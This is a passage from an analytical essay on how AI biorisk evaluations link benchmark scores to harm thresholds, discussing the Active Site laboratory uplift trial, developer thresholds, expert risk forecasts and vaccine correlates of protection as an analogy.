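- production of a harmless virus
- measurement of RNA

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used unrelated, harmless materials in each task, so nobody carried out the whole process.

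People in the assisted group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 and the Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 families. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block hazardous requests, so those classifiers can't explain a small effect.

The assessors didn't know which participants had used a model. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the standard for success in virus production because the materials they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

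### What the novices achieved

The model-assisted group did slightly worse on the main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of its 77 members succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the control group. One more success in the assisted group would have made the two rates almost equal.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
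| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

(The rounded percentages follow from the ratios and differences that the researchers published.)

Cell culture came closest to a clear gain. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from models, gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). The assisted group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

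This is suggestive, but the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If models had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 19%.

So few people finished the harder tasks that the researchers also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in all. A larger share of the assisted group than of the unassisted group reached each step except the last one in cloning. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If a model only leads more people to start, the assisted group can stay ahead for several later steps.

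A separate statistical analysis of each task estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further. The researchers had also chosen one intermediate milestone per task in advance. A larger share of the assisted group reached it in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement, and 13% of each group reached it in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

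Finally, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42. If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to beforehand. The estimate is also for an average task, and an attacker would have to complete a series of them.

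### What the intervals exclude

The confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it, but are hard to reconcile with models tripling it. In absolute terms, the interval runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with models to one 7 points higher.

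The lack of a significant difference does not rule out uplift, because the trial had little power to detect it. The researchers had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the assisted group to complete the core tasks. Actual completion rates were much lower, and at those rates they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose that, before the trial, we thought it equally likely that models double the odds and that they have no effect. Then we hear only that the difference wasn't significant. A doubling would produce that result 64% of the time and no effect would produce it about 95% of the time, so the chance of a doubling becomes

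0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The news lowers our estimate only from 50% to 40%. The full results are more informative than the headline, but they are still inconclusive.

The trial gives some evidence that gains on written tasks shrink in the laboratory. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were about three and a half times as accurate with models, which is above the trial's upper limit for the core tasks. For cloning, the trial's upper limit was 1.69, which excludes even a doubling.

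Comparing the written-task figure of 4.16 with the laboratory figure of 1.42 exaggerates how much the gain shrinks, because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. Some laboratory tasks also left little room for a large ratio. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate couldn't have doubled even if everyone with a model had succeeded. As an odds ratio, the gain in cell culture is about 1.8, which is well below 4.16 but not negligible. The two studies differed in their participants and tasks as well as their settings.

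### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The pattern across tasks in the trial doesn't fit very well with the explanation sceptics might offer, that manual skill is the main obstacle. Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends on careful handling and on recognising healthy cells by eye. The researchers expected novices to find it hard, yet more than half of the control group taught themselves to do it in eight weeks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People can apparently learn a good deal of manual skill from videos, without a mentor or a model.

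The novices had much more trouble with cloning. They had to choose suitable materials, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

This may explain why the assisted group didn't do better on the main measure. About 14 people with models succeeded in virus production, compared with nine without. But only four of the 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Cloning may have held back people who could do the rest, though the numbers are very small.

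*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) supports this interpretation. It presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. In their illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

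If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's results may not hold for newer models, because better models can give better advice even if novices' manual skills don't improve. But this analysis included no laboratory tests of the newer models. A novice might still describe the problem badly, ignore a correct answer or fail to carry it out.

The errors are also a problem for written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* says that the researchers chose the models for their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning problems. The VCT leaves out general molecular biology, so it might easily have missed a weakness in cloning. It is more surprising that models chosen partly for how well they solved cloning problems gave so much bad advice about cloning. The novices may have had trouble describing their problems, as the people in the medical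 trial did.

Some participants probably got less from the models than they could have. Participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that more use wouldn't help, because people whose experiments are failing have more reason to ask for help. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

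### The Los Alamos study

Only one other public study comes close to addressing the same question, and it is far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. They had about three days and up to two attempts to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

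Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with o1 had finished. The paper gives the control group's total as three (60%), but its account of the attempts adds up to two (40%).

Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret. Their help may have narrowed the gap by assisting people who had no model, or widened it by showing others how to write better prompts. An attacker with an expert on hand would also need a model less. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that its results are consistent with uplift.

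The study is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and process video, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that studies like theirs should aim for statistical significance, because people vary widely and success is hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and using tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that any uplift is easy to see. The Active Site trial shows the risk of using such hard tasks. Almost nobody completed its core tasks with or without a model, and the researchers learned most from the intermediate steps.

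No trial of novices using 2026 models in a laboratory appears to have been published yet. New written and computer-based tests are easier to produce than such trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than written questions are, because real data can be ambiguous or contradictory. But the agents do the tasks themselves, so the result is another standalone score.

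### One measured point on the curve

The Active Site trial provides a measured laboratory effect to set beside a range of test scores, which no comparison of novices and experts could do. Two of the leading models available to participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, score about 38% and 44% on the VCT. This gives us roughly one point on the curve relating score to uplift. At a score of around 40%, models multiply novices' success on a typical task by about 1.4.

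Both coordinates of this point are uncertain. Participants switched between models, and stronger models became available partway through, so no single score describes the help they had. The uplift could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. The Los Alamos study doesn't provide a usable second point, because its task was different, experts stepped in, and ten people are too few to estimate a ratio.

Even a perfectly precise point couldn't show where the curve turns. Suppose that a task requires ten correct pieces of advice, that errors are independent, and that a novice can't recognise a wrong answer. The chance of getting all ten right is the model's accuracy raised to the tenth power:

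| Accuracy of each piece of advice | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A trial with a model at 70% accuracy would find almost no benefit, and would not show that a model at 90% would be more than ten times as likely to get a novice through the task. But if only one novice in ten could do the handwork even with perfect advice, the success rate could never exceed 10%, however accurate the model became. A trial at 70% could give similar results in either case, so researchers would need to measure uplift again with a better model to tell which one applies.

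The latest scores on the full VCT, between 55% and 61%, are well above the point at which the trial measured uplift. The trial doesn't show whether uplift at those scores is still about 1.4, somewhat higher, or several times higher. A developer that would act only if models tripled novices' success on tasks like these has reasonable evidence that the mid-2025 models it tested fell short, but the trial doesn't settle the question for a developer that would act at a ratio of 1.5, because the interval extends well to either side of that figure.

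Neither developer can infer the added risk of an attack directly from these ratios. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a working process, and none of them was trying to hurt anyone. To estimate the chance of an attack from success in this laboratory, the developers need further estimates, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected from forecasters.

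## How much added risk is too much?

Even if those estimates gave the exact added risk for any test score, a developer would still need a limit on how much added risk is acceptable to find the harm threshold.

Suppose releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 0.3% to 0.4%. This would kill at least 100 more people a year on average (0.001 × 100,000). If the model also sped up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year, people with different values could disagree about whether to release it. Someone who counts only expected deaths would release it. Someone who thinks rare disasters deserve extra weight might refuse, and so might someone who thinks a company has no right to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

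Regulators in other fields choose tolerances. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. The regulator had to choose that figure rather than derive it from aerodynamics, since a stricter one would make flying safer but more expensive. But because the rule gives both a severity and a frequency, an engineer can work out whether a design meets it.

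### How developers word their limits

AI developers word their biological limits much more loosely. A model reaches Anthropic's lower limit if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons, according to *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. It reaches a higher limit, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very rare expertise that a novel weapon requires. OpenAI's High level covers "meaningful" help to novices with known threats. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that these lower limits and Google DeepMind's were very similar.

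None of these wordings includes a number. Two people could agree that a model raises novices' success at some task from 5% to 7% and still disagree about whether this is "meaningful" or "significant". They would be disagreeing about how much added risk to tolerate, but because of the wording, they can seem to be disagreeing about the model. Murray and colleagues point out that frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, not for risk, and that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong.

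In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) cites the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework as damage of $100 billion. That figure sets how bad an outcome has to be, but not what probability of it OpenAI would accept.

Developers have also set numerical limits for individual tests. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic gave clear limits for its biological evaluations, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. OpenAI later published indicative thresholds for GPT-6 Astra, but these are expert scores, so they don't specify an amount of added risk either.

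### Anthropic's fivefold limit

The most explicit limit comes from a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

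Anthropic said that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk "at acceptable levels" and that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Ho and Berg point out that the upper limit may be impossible to reach. It is five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. If the best possible score is 100%, no group could show more than fourfold uplift, and even a model that wrote everyone a perfect plan would stay below the level of significant additional risk. They add that the scale might go above 100%, since the system card gave no range for the scores.

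Anthropic also stated the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it did not define. If this means the assisted score minus the control score, the limit becomes 105%, which has the same problem. Ho and Berg suggest a different formula:

raw uplift = (assisted score − control score) ÷ assisted score

With fivefold uplift, this equals 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, regardless of the control group's score. The two limits would then be the same limit in different units, but it would still be unreachable on a scale that ends at 100%.

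Anthropic may instead have expected a control score of about 20%. A perfect assisted score would then be five times as high and 80 points higher, which would explain both numbers. This is a guess. Anthropic did not explain the scale when it presented the trial again that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

Whether a model exceeds a limit on a ratio also depends on the control group's score. Opus 4's users averaged 63% and the control group averaged 25%, an uplift of about 2.5, which is below the lower limit of 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9 and Opus 4 would have been over that limit, even with the same scores from its users. With so few people in each group, a three-point difference could easily come from who happened to sign up.

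Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had also set the limit conservatively, using a threshold similar to one for real-world performance even though it considered written plans much weaker evidence.

Anthropic set its limit on the VCT at the expert average of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4 exceeded it, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, yet Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need the stronger safeguards. So even the developer that formally set a limit at expert level didn't treat crossing it as decisive.

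By publishing 2.8 and 5, Anthropic gave outsiders something to check, which its competitors had not done. But outsiders can't see the "threat analysis" behind those numbers, which presumably combined an estimate of how uplift changes the chance of an attack with a view about how much change is acceptable. Someone who thinks the limit is too high therefore can't tell whether they disagree with Anthropic's estimate or with its tolerance for risk. Anthropic itself was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and later wrote that its staff debate the size of the risk.

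### From a virology score to a yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters made the estimate that developers leave unstated. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then said how their answers would change if AI models reached each of thirteen capabilities by early 2026.

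The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and some other capabilities had similar effects. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought no model would match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched it by April 2025.

This turns a comparison between groups directly into a risk estimate. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, which a decision-maker could compare with the added risk they would tolerate. But the respondents had no data on what novices can do with a model that scores at that level. Each had to account for every step between a good answer and an attack in a single judgement.

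Another answer from the same survey suggests that this judgement was difficult. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on written questions, although making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about virology. The gap may be noise, but the risk given for the written score should have been well below the risk given for the laboratory skill.

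One explanation is that a conditional forecast reflects more than the effect of its condition. If we hear that a town has ordered extra snowploughs, we should expect more snow, though snowploughs don't cause it. An expert who expects top-team performance after 2030, and is told to imagine it in early 2026, should conclude that AI is improving faster than expected in many ways. Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect those other improvements, so we can't treat the 1.2-point increase as the risk that a VCT score adds.

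The condition has since come true, which gives us a rough check. After o3 had matched the top team, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people for its later study of the Active Site trial. They also estimated the risk for 2028, though their question was slightly broader because it counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, not 1.5%. The respondents were a different mix of people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, if experts thought this score made an epidemic five times as likely, we would expect the later survey to show some sign of it.

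A harm threshold is valid only for a particular set of safeguards. In the 2025 survey's scenario where half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, the median risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers stopped people from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Someone who tolerates half a percentage point of added risk would reject this capability without those measures, because it adds 0.95 points, but accept it with them, because it adds 0.1 points.

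### What forecasters expected from the laboratory

The 77 respondents in the later study were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the Active Site results came out, they predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
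| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the result. The institute warns that these groups are small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But the 2025 estimate of 1.5% came from specialists with similar backgrounds, and it depended partly on how easily they thought people could turn advice into laboratory success. If they were as optimistic about novices as the virologists in this table, their risk estimates were probably too high.

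Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems about right, since the trial had little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Individual estimates vary widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, 200 times as much. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a similar gap in an earlier forecasting tournament, where the median biorisk expert put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Because estimates differ this much, a developer's decision could depend more on whose estimate it uses than on which model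 it tests.

Estimates were much closer together in the second survey, which the institute sees as growing consensus. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts, and that can make answers converge even when nobody has learned anything about the risk.

### If risk rose in proportion to success

The simplest way to get from a laboratory trial to a risk is to assume that the two rise together. If novices become twice as likely to succeed, the yearly risk doubles:

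risk with the model = 0.3% × uplift

The institute's respondents assumed a weaker link between uplift and risk than the proportional rule does. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 5% of the control group and 25% of the assisted group completed the core tasks. Their median risk estimate rose to only 0.7%, whereas the proportional rule would give 1.5% for this fivefold uplift.

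They may have reasoned that novices account for only part of the risk. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, and neither would become more likely because beginners got better at cell culture. If f is the share of the original risk that rises with novices' success, then

risk with the model = 0.3% × [1 + f × (uplift − 1)]

An uplift of 5 and a risk of 0.7% give f = 1/3. The table applies both rules to the Active Site estimate for a typical task (1.42) and to both ends of its interval.

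| Uplift | Risk if all of it is proportional | Risk if a third of it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| 1.42 | 0.43% | 0.34% |
| 2.62 | 0.79% | 0.46% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Even under the proportional rule, a risk of 1.5% requires a fivefold uplift, nearly twice the upper end of the interval for mid-2025 models. The laboratory evidence so far therefore doesn't support the 2025 experts' estimate, though it has little bearing on the stronger models released since.

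Risk could also rise faster than success on a single task. If an attacker must succeed at two independent tasks, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance roughly doubles and the proportional rule gives 0.6% instead of 0.43%. Some people who would never have tried might also do so once success seemed realistic.

Righetti's 2025 model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups. He supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people capable of an attack then rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises less because most of the newly capable people are not biologists with doctorates, and Righetti assumes that they are far less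 likely to attempt an attack. It would rise even less if he didn't also assume that AI doubles the rate at which these people try.

Righetti puts the added harm at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion. To judge whether this is too much, he in effect uses tolerances that institutions have already stated. He compares the figure with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and with the categories in frameworks like the British government's National Risk Register, and concludes that some targeted safeguards would probably be necessary. His estimate is very uncertain, since his 90% interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%.

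The amount of added risk an agency tolerates can matter as much as any of these estimates. Suppose two agencies accept the proportional rule and a starting risk of 0.3%, but one tolerates an extra 0.1 percentage points and the other an extra 0.5. The stricter agency reaches its limit at an uplift of 1.33, so the Active Site estimate of 1.42 exceeds it. The other reaches its limit at 2.67, so even the top of the interval is acceptable.

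### Asking experts to interpret a benchmark

A single question covering every step from a test score to an epidemic is hard for an expert to answer. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question about cybercrime: how likely is a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems through a fraudulent email to create and deploy working malware? Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% for a group without an AI model.

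To vary the model's ability, they used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating, the time that the fastest human team took to solve it. The workshop went as follows:

1. The organisers picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.
2. For each puzzle, experts imagined that it was the hardest one a model could solve, and privately estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help.
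3. They discussed their answers in two separate groups.
4. They gave revised estimates, which the researchers averaged and joined into a curve.

The curve relates benchmark performance to the chance of a real event. The experts put the criminals' chance of success at 30% to 35% with models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

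Much of that range came from disagreement between the groups. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

On the fourth puzzle, three people in the group that was optimistic about the model answered 40%, 55% and 60% before the discussion, and two people in the sceptical group answered 32% and 35%. Afterwards, the answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in the optimistic group, and 33% and 33% in the sceptical group. People moved towards the others in their own group, and the gap between the groups grew. If the organisers had divided the experts differently, the final estimates might have been different.

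The workshop was only a pilot. Seven people answered throughout, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle. Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time.

In their December 2025 methodology, Murray and colleagues extend the approach to a whole chain of events:

1. Choose specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
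2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that might show how much AI changes them.
5. Ask experts how each estimate changes at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the range of values that experts consider plausible.

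The result would be a statement such as "if a model scores above X, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". A regulator that tolerates up to $1 billion a year could then use X as a harm threshold.

The obvious objection is that this method uses opinions where it should use data. The simulation in the last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the answer, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If every expert overestimates how much a puzzle-solving model helps a criminal, the final range will be precise but wrong. Peppin and colleagues want policymakers to rely instead on precise threat models and realistic, properly controlled experiments.

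For the last links in the chain, though, the data may never exist. If the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of getting through twenty years without one would be 94%, compared with 74% if the risk were 1.5%. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore hardly help us choose between the estimates, and better evidence would come from the very epidemics we want to prevent. Nuclear regulators also rely on structured expert judgement about accidents that are too rare to count.

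Developers already rely on judgement, often with less structure. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach the CB-2 limit, but notes that the decision depended heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. A published model with a number for each step at least lets critics find the step they dispute.

The objection is stronger for the middle links, where researchers can collect data. The Active Site trial showed that most experts had overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own workshop. They think more hacking puzzles won't help, because the experts disagreed about what a solved puzzle means for a real attack, and they recommend uplift studies that measure the steps of an attack more directly.

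## What evidence would tie a score to a threshold

An uplift study doesn't produce a harm threshold by itself. Active Site measured uplift in a laboratory, but only for models of roughly one ability level, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much uplift would be too much. To tie a score to a threshold, a developer or regulator needs seven things:

1. A threat model that names the actor and the obstacle. Experts outscore novices on countless tests, and only a threat model can show which of those tests concern something that stops attackers.
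2. A control group. Experts' scores show what years of training add, while a control group shows what the actor could do without the model.
3. Uplift measured with models at several score levels. Each of these models supplies one point on the curve that relates score to uplift. A ranking of groups supplies none.
4. An outcome close to the real obstacle, such as a working laboratory result. Group comparisons usually stop at the written answer.
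5. A stated tolerance, which no comparison of groups contains.
6. An uncertainty range and a decision rule. A ranking can be perfectly certain and still leave the threshold anywhere on the scale.
7. Rechecking as models and users change. Experts may outscore novices for decades, but a model can become more useful within months as people learn to use it.

The early items constrain the later ones. A test of the risk from half-trained biologists needs half-trained biologists in its control group and a harder laboratory task than a test of the risk from beginners. Evaluators should set the tolerance and the decision rule before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose ones that let a favoured model pass.

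### Amazon's decision rule

Amazon has tried a rule of this kind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, either with a pre-release model or with only the internet. Some first planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which the model had influenced.

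The researchers would declare "material uplift" only if a grade improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. Requiring significance makes it less likely that a chance difference will count as uplift, and the 10% minimum excludes trivial gains that a large study could still find significant.

Experts also judged whether the model-assisted plans contained expert-level instruction. The cut score for this was 10% of plans.

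| Type of weapon | Plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model passed the expert-level mark in all four areas but showed material uplift in only one. The chemical and radiological plans had almost the same share of expert-level ratings but opposite results on uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". Amazon then added safeguards, and when the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the limits.

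The rule corrects for many comparisons and requires gains in both kinds of planning, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore doesn't mean there was no uplift. The outcome is an expert's opinion of a document, since nobody carried out a plan. A 10% gain on a grading scale doesn't measure risk, so someone would still have to estimate what it means for the chance of an attack.

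### Götting's correlates of uplift

Even a perfect trial describes only the models that people used in it. Götting's SecureBio essay proposes a way to extend the results to later models, using what he calls "correlates of uplift". These are results on cheap tests that researchers have calibrated against a few laboratory trials. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Run a trial and keep detailed records of how people use the models.
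2. Find the points where a model's advice made people succeed or fail.
3. Find or write test questions about those points.
4. Check whether differences between models on these questions match the differences in uplift.
5. Run the questions on every new model.

Götting thinks this could make estimates about ten times cheaper, and that a few good trials could support a much larger programme of routine testing.

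The reanalysis of the Active Site trial by Rodriguez and colleagues is a start on the second step. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the cloning task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several candidates, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

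If a better model had led all 60 to the right choices, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This is a rough guess, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at the laboratory work. But it suggests that a written test of those choices might predict uplift in cloning better than the VCT does. Researchers could check this by giving novices a model that does well on such a test.

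A reader who commented on Götting's essay liked the idea but expected it to require "a lot of assumptions" without giving a clean answer. The idea also depends on records that a trial aimed only at a yes-or-no result might not keep. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should mainly describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. But developers face one whenever they decide whether to release a model. They need such a description to choose a correlate, and enough participants to check that the correlate works.

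### How vaccine researchers find a protective level

Götting took the name from "correlates of protection", which are immune measurements, such as antibody levels, that predict whether a vaccine will prevent a disease.

For example, a measles outbreak began at an American university shortly after a blood drive, so researchers had blood samples from before the students were exposed. In *Measles Antibody*, Chen, Markowitz and colleagues (1990) compared the donors' antibody levels with whether they became ill. Eight of the nine donors with levels of 120 or below developed measles, but none of the 71 with higher levels did.

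This is good evidence for a line near 120, because the researchers knew both the level and the outcome for each person. But the line depends on which outcome we want to prevent. Some donors well above 120 had a sharp rise in antibodies afterwards, which suggests the virus had infected them without causing typical measles. We would need a higher line to prevent infection as well as illness.

Suppose the researchers had only compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, and had found average antibody levels of 1,000 and 10. They could have concluded that the vaccine produces antibodies. But the protective level could have been 50, 120 or 600 without changing either average, because the comparison doesn't require anyone to be exposed to the virus. An expert baseline likewise doesn't show which score corresponds to a harm threshold.

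Researchers can learn more from the two groups if they also count how many people in each fall ill. Suppose that everyone above some level c is safe and that everyone below it is equally at risk. Then

share of cases prevented = 1 − (share of vaccinated people below c) ÷ (share of unvaccinated people below c)

If a vaccine prevents 90% of cases and 95% of unvaccinated people are below the protective antibody level, then 9.5% of vaccinated people must be below it too. Researchers can look for the level that fits this ratio. *Estimating the Protective Concentration of Anti-Pneumococcal Capsular Polysaccharide Antibodies* (Siber, Chang and colleagues, 2007) used this approach for pneumococcal vaccines and arrived at 0.35 micrograms per millilitre. This was possible only because earlier trials had counted cases of disease.

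Protection often rises gradually with antibody level, so someone has to choose a point on the curve as the threshold. For influenza, researchers have long used a level of 40 on a standard antibody test, which corresponds to roughly 50% protection in adults. In *Hemagglutination Inhibition Antibody Titers as a Correlate of Protection for Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Children*, Black, Nicolay and colleagues (2011) found that a level of 40 corresponded to only about 22% protection in young children, and that 50% protection required about 110. Likewise, a test score that predicts uplift in undergraduates might not predict the same uplift in laboratory technicians.

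The parallel is limited because antibodies help fight the virus, whereas a test score is only a sign of something else and does not itself help a model's user. Vaccine researchers can also observe the disease they want to prevent, while hazard testers have to stop at a harmless laboratory task and estimate the rest.

### The smallest difference that matters

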